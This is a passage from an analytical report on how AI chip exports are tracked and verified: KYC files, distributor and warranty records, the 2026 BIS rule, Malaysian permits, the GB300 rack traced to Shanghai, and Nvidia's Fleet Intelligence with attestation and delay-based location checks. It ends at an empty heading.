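Megaspeed was a harder case. It had been an independent company under that name only since 2023, so a careful seller should have noticed its short history. However, it had real data centres, and Nvidia had assessed its land, power and buildings. An operator with genuine sites could pass the infrastructure check and still send part of its purchases elsewhere, particularly if it bought from several sellers and gave each the same destination. Each seller could correctly confirm that the site had room for its own order, but the sellers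 would discover that the combined orders exceeded the site's capacity only if they compared their files.

BIS also advises caution when a purchaser's address is in a country to which the export would need a licence, and when a cloud company will not or cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The 2026 rule later addressed where cloud users are headquartered, but in 2025 a cloud company's refusal to answer was only a reason to investigate further.

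The US government had already made KYC a condition of sale for one group of chips before November 2026. In January it began considering applications to sell certain lower-performance accelerators, including the H200, to China. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify, among other things, that the recipient "has demonstrated sufficient security procedures". Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the importing customer or distributor in China must also vet its own customers and users, including remote users. The American exporter therefore depends on the importer's checks. It can ask for the results, but it may have few ways of testing them.

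### What a distributor tells its supplier

A distributor's file on the end user does not automatically reach the server maker or chip designer. Distributors that hold stock typically send their suppliers two regular reports. The sales report, often called a point-of-sale report, lists the part numbers, quantities and prices of what the distributor sold during a week or month, and often has a column for the customer. The stock report lists what remains in the warehouse.

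Suppliers use these reports to plan production and pay sales commissions. They can also check a distributor's sales report against its stock report. If a distributor started the month with 50 servers, received 100 and reported selling 120, it should have 30 left. If it reported only 20 in stock, 10 would be unaccounted for. The supplier might find that they were stolen, lent to a customer for testing, or sold without being entered in the sales report. The comparison works less well when the server maker ships directly to the user, because those servers never enter the distributor's stock.

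Distributors have commercial reasons to leave the customer's name out of their reports to suppliers. A supplier that knows who is buying can offer to sell to the customer directly, or pass the name to a rival distributor. The distributor may also have promised the customer confidentiality. It might then enter a code, a country or just "reseller". Sometimes the distributor does not know the end user because it sold to another reseller, so it enters that reseller's name in the customer column. A supplier that reads the column as a list of end users would then wrongly conclude that the reseller runs the machines.

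A manufacturer can use discounts to learn who a distributor's customers are. In a common arrangement, the manufacturer agrees to a lower price for one large customer. The distributor pays the normal price first, then claims back the difference by naming the customer that received the goods, usually with an invoice as proof. This produces better records, but it also gives a dishonest distributor a reason to name the customer with the discount when it sold the goods to someone else. To detect this, the manufacturer would need to ask the named customer.

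In 2024, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments about how their chips kept turning up in Russian weapons, and criticised how little the companies did to check their distributors. Most of those chips were cheap, ordinary components that distributors sell by the thousand to many small buyers. Accelerators are easier to follow because each costs tens of thousands of dollars and large orders go to relatively few companies. The inquiry is still relevant because the manufacturers had sales reports available and failed to stop the diversion.

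### The rule of November 2026

The rule BIS announced on 16 November 2026 combines the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil with the controls on renting out computing power. The Johor order now needs a licence because the servers are going to Malaysia and the end user is Australian. BIS considers each application individually, taking account of how well the country controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, according to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026). If the end user were an American cloud company, the seller would not need a licence under this part of the rule but would have to report the sale.

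Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, says in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* that the rule would hit Singapore's "traders and system integrators" who buy servers there and ship them on. These companies used to decide for themselves whether the buyer was acceptable, but now they need US permission for such sales. BIS will also receive applications describing transactions previously recorded only in private files.

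The controls on renting apply everywhere outside the United States, once a data centre provides companies from the restricted countries with more than 12 million units of processing performance. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s, 334 B200s or four of Nvidia's GB300 racks would exceed the threshold. If the 800 accelerators in the Johor order were H100s, they would total about 12.7 million units, just enough to need a licence on this ground if a Chinese company rented them all. They would use about a tenth of the 10 megawatts at which BIS suggested in 2025 that extra scrutiny should apply.

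BIS also says that a 2023 rule already requires a licence if a company from a restricted country uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that this control "is not, and has never been limited" to the recipients of the hardware. Lawyers dispute that history. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier data-centre deals "significant but contestable". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) points out that BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that the export regulations did not cover the supply of computing capacity.

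The two tests can give different answers. A data centre that rents 300 of its 400 H100s to a Shenzhen company provides only 4.7 million units, which is below the new threshold, but it would need a licence on BIS's reading of the 2023 rule because it is renting out 75% of its capacity to that company. A data centre that rents 800 of its 10,000 H100s to the same company exceeds the new threshold, although this is only 8% of its capacity. The seller cannot apply either test without knowing who the tenants are and how much they rent.

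The table lists what the rule requires sellers to do with this information, as National Law Review and Katten describe it.

| Occasion | What the seller must do | Information involved |
|---|---|---|
| Before a sale to a foreign data centre | Obtain evidence of the data centre's own KYC checks and be able to show it to BIS | Whether companies or people from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers |
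| At a sale without a licence | Notify the recipient in writing | That a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission, and that the recipient must follow BIS's KYC guidance |
| By the first business day of the month after an exempt sale to a US-headquartered company in the five countries | Report to BIS | The parties and their ultimate parents, destination, any additional end users, export-control category, product name and stock code, processing performance, quantity and date |
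| When relying on the exemption for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in a shop | File details with BIS | The customer, the processing performance provided and the checks carried out |

BIS also now presumes that a seller knows of a prohibited use if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, unless the seller resolves the problem before the sale. Under the 2025 guidance, a customer's unwillingness to provide an assurance was only a possible red flag. The change should lead sellers to record more of the names of data centres' customers, or at least evidence of how data centres screen them.

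A tenant's name may still not be enough. According to Holland & Knight, the rule covers companies outside the restricted countries that train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. A server maker might therefore need to know whom its customer's tenants serve. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not oblige anyone to provide this information, and that it is unclear whether a data centre must add together the amounts it provides to separate restricted customers. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 5 million units, they would exceed the threshold only if their amounts were added together, so two honest sellers could reach different conclusions about the same data centre.

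The monthly reports look more useful for an inventory than an ordinary invoice. A line that read "32 racks" would also give the product's name, stock code and processing performance, so a reader could convert it to 2,304 GPUs. But the reports cover only US-headquartered recipients in five countries, and BIS would have to learn about other legal shipments there from licence applications. Neither source would include chips that arrived before the rule, unless the holder later needed a licence to transfer them or change their use.

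The reports may also contain duplicates. Katten and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both say the exporter files the report, but Morrison Foerster says the duty also covers companies that re-export or transfer the goods. A server maker might report 100 servers going to an American company's warehouse in Singapore, and that company might report the same servers a month later when it sends them to Malaysia. National Law Review's list of required fields does not include serial numbers, so anyone adding up the reports would have to compare dates, names and quantities to avoid counting those servers twice.

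The rule also makes it harder for distributors to keep customers' names from their suppliers. If the server maker is the exporter, it has to identify the end users to BIS, and the distributor must either give it the names or let it miss the deadline. Data centres that already provide significant amounts of computing power to companies from restricted countries must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. BIS could learn from their applications about tenants whose names no seller had asked for.

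### Malaysia's export permits

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required its own permit to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. Anyone doing either must also notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if the item is not on Malaysia's list of strategic goods, according to Evertiq's *Malaysia imposes trade permits for AI chips of US origin* (2025). The rule took effect immediately, The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* reported.

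The permits could show when servers leave Malaysia, which American sellers' files do not. The Johor servers would not need a permit to enter Malaysia and stay there, but they would need one if the cloud company later sent them to Indonesia. Few other documents would record a departure so long after the original sale. The disclosure of GPU imports that Malaysia's trade minister promised in November 2026 would cover arrivals. With records of both arrivals and departures, Malaysian officials could in principle estimate their country's stock without asking Nvidia.

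However, only people who intend to export openly will apply for a permit. Officials would also have to decide what "US origin" means for a chip that an American company designed and a Taiwanese factory made. The customs form for a finished server may well list Taiwan or Malaysia as the country of origin, so a clerk searching for American goods would miss the server.

### What the buyer said before the sale

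Almost everything in a know-your-customer (KYC) file comes from the buyer, who provides the registration papers, names the end user, gives the address and often introduces the seller to the data centre. These documents may agree with each other only because the same person prepared them all. In several diversion cases, prosecutors have alleged that buyers gave false end-user statements. Even a false statement has some value, because it gives investigators a signature and an address to visit.

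The rest of the file can go out of date even if the buyer was honest. The Australian company might sign its statement in March, receive its servers in June and lose its main tenant in September. It could then rent the machines to someone else, sell them, or be taken over by a company with a Chinese parent. The 2026 rule requires whoever has the chips to seek permission if the new use is restricted, but the distributor's file would still list the tenant from March. Katten recommends that data-centre owners include audit, suspension and termination rights in their contracts, but the distributor would learn of a new tenant this way only if the data centre told it.

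A visit before delivery has a similar weakness. An inspector who goes to Johor in March can confirm that the hall has a megawatt of power and space for 100 servers, but not that the servers are installed there, because they have not arrived yet.

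## What warranty and repair records show

A seller's customer file usually ends at delivery, but a warranty record can continue for years because manufacturers use it to settle who pays when a machine breaks. To get a free repair, an owner must tell the manufacturer which machine failed and where to send the spare part. Unlike a buyer filling in an end-user statement, the owner usually benefits from reporting both accurately.

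### How a warranty record begins and grows

The manufacturer creates a warranty record from the sale, entering the serial number, model, first buyer, start date and period of cover. The start date depends on the company's policy. Supermicro counts from its invoice date. Under its *General Warranty*, the Taiwanese server maker MiTAC starts cover when it ships the goods to its first authorised distributor, so part of the period can pass while a server sits in a warehouse. Gigabyte's *Enterprise Products Warranty Information* also uses the invoice date, except for equipment that needs installation at the customer's premises, which is covered from the day it is fully installed and working there.

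Gigabyte's installation date is more useful for an inventory than an invoice date, because it implies that someone saw the machine running at a particular site. Nvidia may have similar evidence for its DGX systems, the servers it sells under its own name, because its published service terms require buyers of DGX systems with more than four GPUs to buy installation too.

Warranty length also varies. Nvidia usually replaces a GPU that fails under warranty, which normally lasts three years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. Supermicro covers labour on its GPU systems for three years but parts for only one. Nvidia's DGX systems come with three years of support, and customers can renew it or buy four or five years at the outset.

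After a sale, the manufacturer adds to its records only when somebody contacts it. To return a product to Supermicro, a customer must first get a return number by supplying the invoice number and date, the model, the serial number and the reason for the return. Nvidia opens a numbered case under the customer's account, and the return can start only after an Nvidia engineer confirms that the customer is covered and that the part needs replacing.

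Nvidia also requires customers to report when they relocate a system with a support contract, because it needs the correct address to deliver a replacement by the next business day. A customer who gives a false address risks having the part sent to the wrong place. A completed repair is therefore fairly good evidence of where a machine was that day, although a customer could have the part sent to an office and forward it.

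### Who owes the repair

An accelerator inside another company's server often has a separate warranty. Gigabyte covers its own server hardware for three years, but GPUs follow the original manufacturer's terms or the purchase order. Supermicro's standard warranty also excludes components from other companies. Nvidia's *Product Warranties* tells customers to contact their distributor or reseller first for most products, and Gigabyte gives its customers the same advice.

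If one of the 800 accelerators in the Johor order failed, the Australian cloud company would probably report it to the Singapore distributor. The distributor would pass the claim to the server maker, which might send the failed board to Nvidia. Each company would record the claim under the name of whoever had contacted it. Nvidia could therefore have a record of a board returned from the server maker's plant in Taiwan, with nothing to connect it to Johor.

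Replacements can also make the count too high. If three of the order's 100 boards fail, Nvidia will have supplied 103 boards for 100 servers, and its list will be right only if Nvidia marks three of them as withdrawn. Both companies sometimes send a replacement before they receive the failed part. Supermicro allows 30 days for the return, and Nvidia requires customers to ship the old equipment within ten days of receiving the new. Supermicro may also use refurbished parts as replacements. A board that failed in Johor could therefore be repaired and put to work in Texas under its old serial number, and an inventory that still listed it in Johor would count it twice.

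### New owners and new countries

Supermicro's warranty applies only to the original purchaser. A company that buys an Nvidia support contract cannot transfer it, and Nvidia may end the support if the hardware changes hands. A second-hand buyer therefore has little to gain from contacting either manufacturer, and their records are likely to keep the first buyer's name. The Taiwanese server maker ASUS lets later owners get repairs, but sends them through the original distributor or reseller.

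Dell allows owners to transfer cover along with the machine but reserves the right to refuse any request. A service contract is valid only in the country or region of purchase. If an owner moves a machine abroad for six months or more, Dell will move the contract on request, provided it offers the service in the new country. Dell's instructions list desktops, laptops and workstations, not data-centre servers. However, in its guide *DELL Hardware Support*, the broadcasting equipment maker Lawo directs customers with Dell servers to the same transfer forms. Lawo says only registered users and authorised owners can open a service call, so a second owner has a strong reason to register.

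Dell's *Bulk Ownership Transfer* describes a form that handles up to 5,000 machines per file and collects much of the information an export-control officer would want. The new owner must say whether it has any link to a country's military and, where applicable, where its parent company has its headquarters. For machines going to China, the form also requires the district, building number and plot number. But Dell lets people enter "Accounts" and "Payable" if they don't know a contact's name, and a row of fives if they don't have a phone number. The instructions don't offer a placeholder for the street address, but they don't require proof of it either.

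Dell's records also depend on its distributors. When a distributor names the end user in its sales report, Dell transfers the ownership record automatically. If the distributor leaves the name out, someone has to file a transfer request. Until then, the warranty record also lacks the end user's name, and the user may only discover this when something breaks.

Outsiders can see very little of these records. Lawo explains that Dell's online lookup shows a machine's warranty and country of registration, but Dell's privacy policy prevents the company from disclosing account information to third parties. The table compares a public lookup with the private records that Supermicro, Nvidia and Dell describe.

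| Record | Information | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public serial-number lookup | Maker and model; for Dell, also the warranty and country of registration | Anyone with the serial number |
| Supermicro return request | Invoice number and date, model, serial number, reason for return | Supermicro and the customer |
| Nvidia support contract | Company, product, dates of cover, serial number where applicable, address for spare parts | Nvidia and the customer |
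| Dell ownership transfer | Service Tag; previous owner and country; new owner's name, address, country, intended use, military links and parent's location | Dell and the parties to the transfer |

### The GB300 rack in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace a rack of restricted Nvidia chips, an investigation summarised in Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*. A Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged the rack, a GB300 NVL72 containing 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, as security for a bank loan of about $14 million. Documents filed with Chinese regulators included the rack's serial number and placed it at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a data centre in Shanghai. Bloomberg entered the serial number in the database, which matched it to a GB300 NVL72 made by Gigabyte, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered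 Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*.

The lookup identified the maker of the rack with that serial number. It also supported the filing, because two separate records gave the same model, and a borrower who invented a serial number would be very unlikely to match a real GB300 rack. It did not prove that the rack was in Shanghai, since a borrower could copy a genuine number from a photograph or packing list. The size of the loan is also a little odd. At roughly $45,000 each, the price in Megaspeed's import records, the rack's 72 processors would cost about $3.2 million, less than a quarter of the sum borrowed. Shuoyao may well have pledged other equipment too.

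Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack or when. It then announced that the rack was a sample machine it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, after obtaining an export permit, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *彭博追查GB300流入中國大陸 技嘉：相關流程完整且合法合規*. At a press conference on 30 November, Gigabyte spokesman Vincent Liu said that the rack should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company did not know how it got there, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.

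Gigabyte's private records therefore added a first buyer and an approximate date within days of Bloomberg's report, although the company did not name the buyer. They also support the filing, because Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped a machine with that number to a country from which someone could have moved it to China. The rack was a sample, and an inventory based on sales invoices could miss samples that a server maker lends or gives away.

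We still don't know how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. The customer may have resold it, moved it or been a front from the start, and a warranty record would look the same in each case. The records also leave the legal position unclear. Gigabyte did not say which government issued its permit, and permission to ship a rack to Malaysia would not authorise anyone to move it on to China. Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers, but the trace does not establish that Megaspeed had any role.

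Gigabyte had required its customers to promise in writing not to divert the hardware, and it believed it had sent the same customer more small shipments after the rack. It said it would stop supplying the customer if it found a breach. Before Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte apparently had no reason to treat this customer's record differently from any other. It learned of the problem because a borrower had listed a serial number in a loan document, rather than through a repair request.

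Bloomberg could not have traced the rack without that number. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips at the same site, but its documents had no serial numbers, according to IBTimes UK. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, there would be 256 in total, more than three times as many as in the Gigabyte rack. Without serial numbers, no one can use a warranty database to trace them.

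Loan documents could be a source of serial numbers elsewhere, because a lender wants to know exactly which machines it can seize. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had raised finance using up to $270 million in AI computing equipment, much of it at the same data centre. But such records omit machines that their owners have not borrowed against.

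### Repairs that never reach the manufacturer

The owner of a diverted machine has little reason to contact Nvidia. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Nvidia told Bloomberg in 2025 that it provides no support or repairs for products subject to export restrictions. If the original buyer helped divert the machine, the owner could send a failed part back to Malaysia for the buyer to claim under warranty, and the warranty record would falsely indicate that the machine had never left the country.

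Owners in China can also go to an independent repair shop. In July 2025 about a dozen small companies there were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, two of them told Reuters. They mainly fixed H100s, which the United States had banned from sale in China before the model was launched. One had a test room with space for 256 servers and was repairing up to 500 AI chips a month, at 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) each. The other said it could repair up to 200 a month for about 10% of a chip's original price.

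Repair prices suggest that using restricted Nvidia products without approved support could make economic sense, although Nvidia told Reuters that it was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". A server with eight H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China at the time, was likely to cost more than 1 million yuan, or at least 125,000 yuan per GPU. The most expensive repair at the first shop cost no more than 16% of that per-GPU price, and the repaired chip was better suited than an H20 to training large models.

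The shops' figures allow a rough estimate of how many chips could be missing from Nvidia's repair records. At full capacity, the two companies would repair 8,400 chips a year. Industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, depending on use and maintenance. At that rate, the two shops would be servicing about 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This may be too high, because the shops may not be working at full capacity and some chips may come back more often. Some are also A100s, which were on sale for more than two years before the US ban and so may have entered China legally. The estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out about ten other shops.

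Supermicro also voids its warranty if anyone else has repaired the product or if someone has removed or altered its identification markings. It may still repair the product for a fee, but an owner who has already found a cheaper shop has little reason to go back.

Honest owners can also drop out of the records. A large cloud company may have its own technicians and spare boards, so the manufacturer might hear of failures only when the company returns a batch of parts, if it returns them at all. Warranties also expire while machines still work. A three-year warranty on the earliest H100s would have ended in late 2025. Supermicro's *24-Hour SuperServer Support Access*, a telephone service that requires a serial number, is open only to owners whose machines are within the standard warranty. A manufacturer may keep the old entry after the warranty expires, but it will not necessarily learn whether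 the owner still runs the machine, has sold it or has scrapped it.

A lack of claims can be informative while a large group of servers is under warranty. If first failures were spread evenly between the second and fifth years, a third of GPUs would fail before the end of the third year. About 96 in every 100 eight-GPU servers would then have at least one failed GPU. The real share could be much lower, because the two-to-five-year estimate comes from people familiar with heavily used chips in China. But if the 100 servers in Johor produced no claims in three years, the server maker would have good reason to ask who was repairing them and whether they were still in Johor.

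### Using warranty records in an inventory

Warranty records are most useful to someone who already has a serial number. The public lookup can then provide the maker and model, and the manufacturer can usually add the sale date and first buyer. The records are much less useful for finding all the machines in a country, and no manufacturer could use them to produce a reliable national total. Dell could list the machines registered in Malaysia, for example, but the list would omit any that owners had brought in without telling Dell and include any that had since left the country.

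The records could still help an auditor check a total that a government had compiled in another way, if the government also listed serial numbers. The auditor could look for numbers that no manufacturer had issued, numbers that belonged to a different model, and machines that a manufacturer had taken back as faulty. If several governments submitted lists, the auditor could also look for machines that appeared in more than one country's list. Public lookups might be enough to run the first two checks on a few machines, but the auditor would need manufacturers' help to check more machines or run the other checks.

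A swapped serial-number sticker could pass these tests if its number belonged to a real machine of the right model that nobody else had declared. The tests would also fail to detect that an owner had removed the accelerators from a rack. Bloomberg's lookup identified a model that should contain 72 GPUs, but only someone who opened the rack could have counted them.

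## What software installed on accelerators reports to the designer

Software running on a server can count the accelerators inside it. Nvidia offers such software, called Fleet Intelligence, free to the owners, operators and tenants of its data-centre GPUs. Fleet Intelligence sends new data every minute by default, whereas a warranty record may go years without an update. However, it covers only enrolled machines, and customers enter the location themselves, according to its documentation.

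### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service to help data centres spot overheating, power spikes and failing parts. It became generally available in May 2026 for the Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of GPU, according to Nvidia's technical post.

To enrol the 100 servers in the Johor example, an administrator at the Australian cloud company would use the company's Nvidia account to create a token, which works like a temporary password. They would then install a small program, called the agent, on each server and give it the token. The agent sends its readings over the internet to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Each server should appear in the company's online inventory within one to five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*.

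By default, the agent sends health data such as temperature, power use and errors every minute, updates the inventory every hour and checks the GPUs' authenticity once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, a page for administrators. If a technician replaced a failed board in Johor, the new board should therefore appear in the inventory within about an hour, without anyone correcting a build record.

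The customer can switch off the hourly inventory and the daily authenticity check. *Usage*, Nvidia's guide to the agent's commands, lists one that disconnects a server from the service, for example when it goes out of use. Nvidia would see no difference between a server that was scrapped and one that was disconnected and shipped to Shenzhen. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the period, whereas US export regulations require sellers to keep records for five years. Someone investigating a two-year-old shipment might find the invoice but no software record, unless the customer had downloaded an inventory report at the time.

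Customers can sort their servers into "compute zones", which are groups in the same data centre, state or country. According to the user guide, an administrator assigns each server to a zone, and a new server stays "Unassigned" until they do. The Australian company could label its Johor servers "Sydney", or move them and forget to change the label. When Nvidia announced the software, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* instead took the zones to mean that the software could detect where the hardware was.

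Nvidia may have other evidence of location, because a server that connects over the internet reveals a network address, which usually indicates a country. But the administrator can send the data through a proxy, an intermediate computer whose address Nvidia would see instead. Many companies use proxies for ordinary security reasons, so finding one would not be evidence of smuggling.

It is also unclear how freely Nvidia can use the data it stores. The company describes the data as managed by the customer, and it does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia could therefore store an inventory that its compliance staff do not have permission to search.

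### How a chip proves its identity

The agent's source code is public, so a customer with full control of a server could alter the agent to report GPUs that do not exist. Attestation, a cryptographic proof that a chip is a particular genuine device, makes this much harder.

The agent first requests measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The GPU signs these with a secret key stored on the chip, and a chain of certificates links that key to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service then checks the signature, compares the measurements with the expected values for that firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. The agent also stores an address for obtaining a nonce, a number used only once. If each signed response must contain a new nonce, a customer cannot sell the chip and then pass the check by replaying an old response.

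Fleet Intelligence performs attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs. It can list an H100 or H200, but without this proof that the chip is there. The chips it cannot attest include some that smugglers are known to want, since H100s were the main model in the Chinese repair shops. The cause may be Nvidia's software rather than the hardware, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a successful prototype on H100s of a location check that relies on attestation.

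Attestation also depends on the key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key. A computer in Malaysia could then use it to answer attestation requests meant for a GPU in China. They propose identifying each GPU by characteristics of its hardware instead, and their method re-identified up to 100% of the GPUs in small tests. It may still confuse some GPUs when it has to distinguish hundreds of thousands.

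### Finding a chip by signal delay

A genuine GPU would pass attestation in Shenzhen as well as in Johor, so attestation does not show where the chip is. To estimate its distance, a computer at a known place, called a landmark server, can send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply. The reply cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that officials can use this limit to rule out more distant places.

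Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go there and back, so the greatest possible distance is the speed multiplied by half the round-trip time:

maximum distance = 200 km/ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

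The chip will usually be much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and both the network and the chip take time to respond. But some links are faster than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious auditor would conclude from a 2-millisecond round trip only that the chip was within 300 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from anywhere within 3,000 km, including Johor and Shenzhen. An honest operator in Johor might have a congested connection, and a smuggler might add delay to hide where a chip is. The auditor would need a faster reply or other evidence to tell them apart.

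Avellar and Grunewald also warn that smugglers could use private high-speed lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. Such lines could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but no line could carry a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in 2 milliseconds. Someone who took over a landmark server could get around that limit by falsifying the server's measurements.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how several landmark servers can narrow down a chip's location. If a chip is within 200 km of a server in Singapore and within 400 km of one in Kuala Lumpur, it must be where the two circles overlap. Fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a network would cost $2.5 million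 to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. By comparison, Indosat paid about $100 million for 32 Blackwell racks.

Supporters of legally required location checks give similar accuracy figures. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, says the method locates a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km), meaning that half of the estimates are further off. It describes this accuracy as enough to identify the country almost perfectly.

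This accuracy should be enough to tell Japan from China, the case study in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, because hundreds of kilometres of sea separate the two countries. It may not be enough for the Johor servers. Johor Bahru, Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam lie within about 60 km of one another, so a typical error could put a chip in the wrong country. An export-control officer may only need to know that the chip isn't in China, but a national inventory has to assign it to Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests using satellite signals to locate chips near sensitive borders, although the chips' owners would probably have to install antennas.

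We don't know whether Fleet Intelligence currently measures the delay in a chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed a software option that used this delay to infer which country a chip was in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Avellar and Grunewald expected the option to appear first on Blackwell chips. Nvidia's *Usage* and *Configuration* pages list no command or setting for it, though Nvidia could time the replies on its own servers. When Nvidia announced in November 2026 that some customers would have to use Fleet Intelligence, it did not explain how it would check location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

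### From an optional tool to a requirement

Fleet Intelligence was voluntary when Nvidia announced it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in South-East Asia now had to enrol in it to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, which gives companies a strong commercial reason to enrol. Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners would also have to do so.

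On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. They will have to provide more information for US government audits about where their products are, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia also said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the requirement starts, which generations of chip it covers or what happens to companies that refuse, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

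Reports also differ on who verifies the equipment. Infobae reports that Fleet Intelligence lets customers verify the identity and location of their equipment in BIS audits, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes Nvidia as verifying them. If a customer only shows BIS its own dashboard, the auditor gets an attested list of newer chips and a location that the customer typed in. A delay measurement by Nvidia would be more independent evidence of location.

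Nvidia could refuse to supply a neocloud that did not enrol, but the neocloud might still get chips from other sellers. GB300s reached Megaspeed five months after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, so Nvidia would also need server makers and distributors to refuse such orders. The requirement also does not apply to enterprises, governments or American cloud companies with data centres abroad, all of which a national inventory would have to count.

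### How many accelerators the software covers

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Trading Center's *Azioni Nvidia, controlli obbligatori per i neocloud esteri* points out that Nvidia did not give the total number in use, so nobody can calculate the share of GPUs covered from its announcement.

The share that Fleet Intelligence covers must be small, judging by the size of a few individual fleets. Nvidia's own cloud service, DGX Cloud, runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. South Korea plans to deploy more than 250,000 in national computing centres and at large companies, according to a summary of the plan by the financial data site Quiver Quantitative. Megaspeed, a cloud company in South-East Asia, and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of hardware between 2023 and November 2025. That would buy about 102,000 GPUs at the roughly $45,000 Megaspeed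 paid for each GB300, and Fleet Intelligence covers about that many worldwide. The Megaspeed estimate is rough because the imports included other models and possibly other equipment.

The covered GPUs are probably not typical of the rest, either. Companies that enrol voluntarily want help running their data centres and have no reason to hide their GPUs. Even if none of the 100,000 were in the wrong country, Nvidia could not conclude the same about chips outside the programme.

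Even if every customer enrolled, the software would miss chips in storage or transit. It also receives nothing from machines that are switched off or from data centres that isolate their networks from the internet for security. In those data centres, the agent can save its readings to a file, but someone has to deliver it, and Nvidia cannot time the machines' replies without a connection.

The software can lose contact with many GPUs at once. In April 2026, the owner of Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia ended Megaspeed's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another company, according to Tom's Hardware. At about 10 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, that would power roughly 55,000 GPUs, ignoring cooling. Megaspeed may not have used all of the capacity, and the machines may have stayed for the next operator. But if Megaspeed had to move them, the software would have lost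 contact with every enrolled GPU until someone installed that GPU elsewhere.

In November 2026, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one". This is consistent with his later testimony about boxed machines that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look at only if "deployments" means machines already installed. An inventory would have to include the boxed machines too.

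If an enrolled machine stopped reporting, Nvidia would still know when it last received data, which GPUs were in the server and whose account they belonged to. If all 100 servers in Johor stopped reporting on the same night, an official could ask the cloud company what had happened while the records were fresh. A change of tenant would not interrupt the reports, because the machines could keep running in the same hall for someone else. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires sellers to investigate tenants separately.

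### The Chip Security Act

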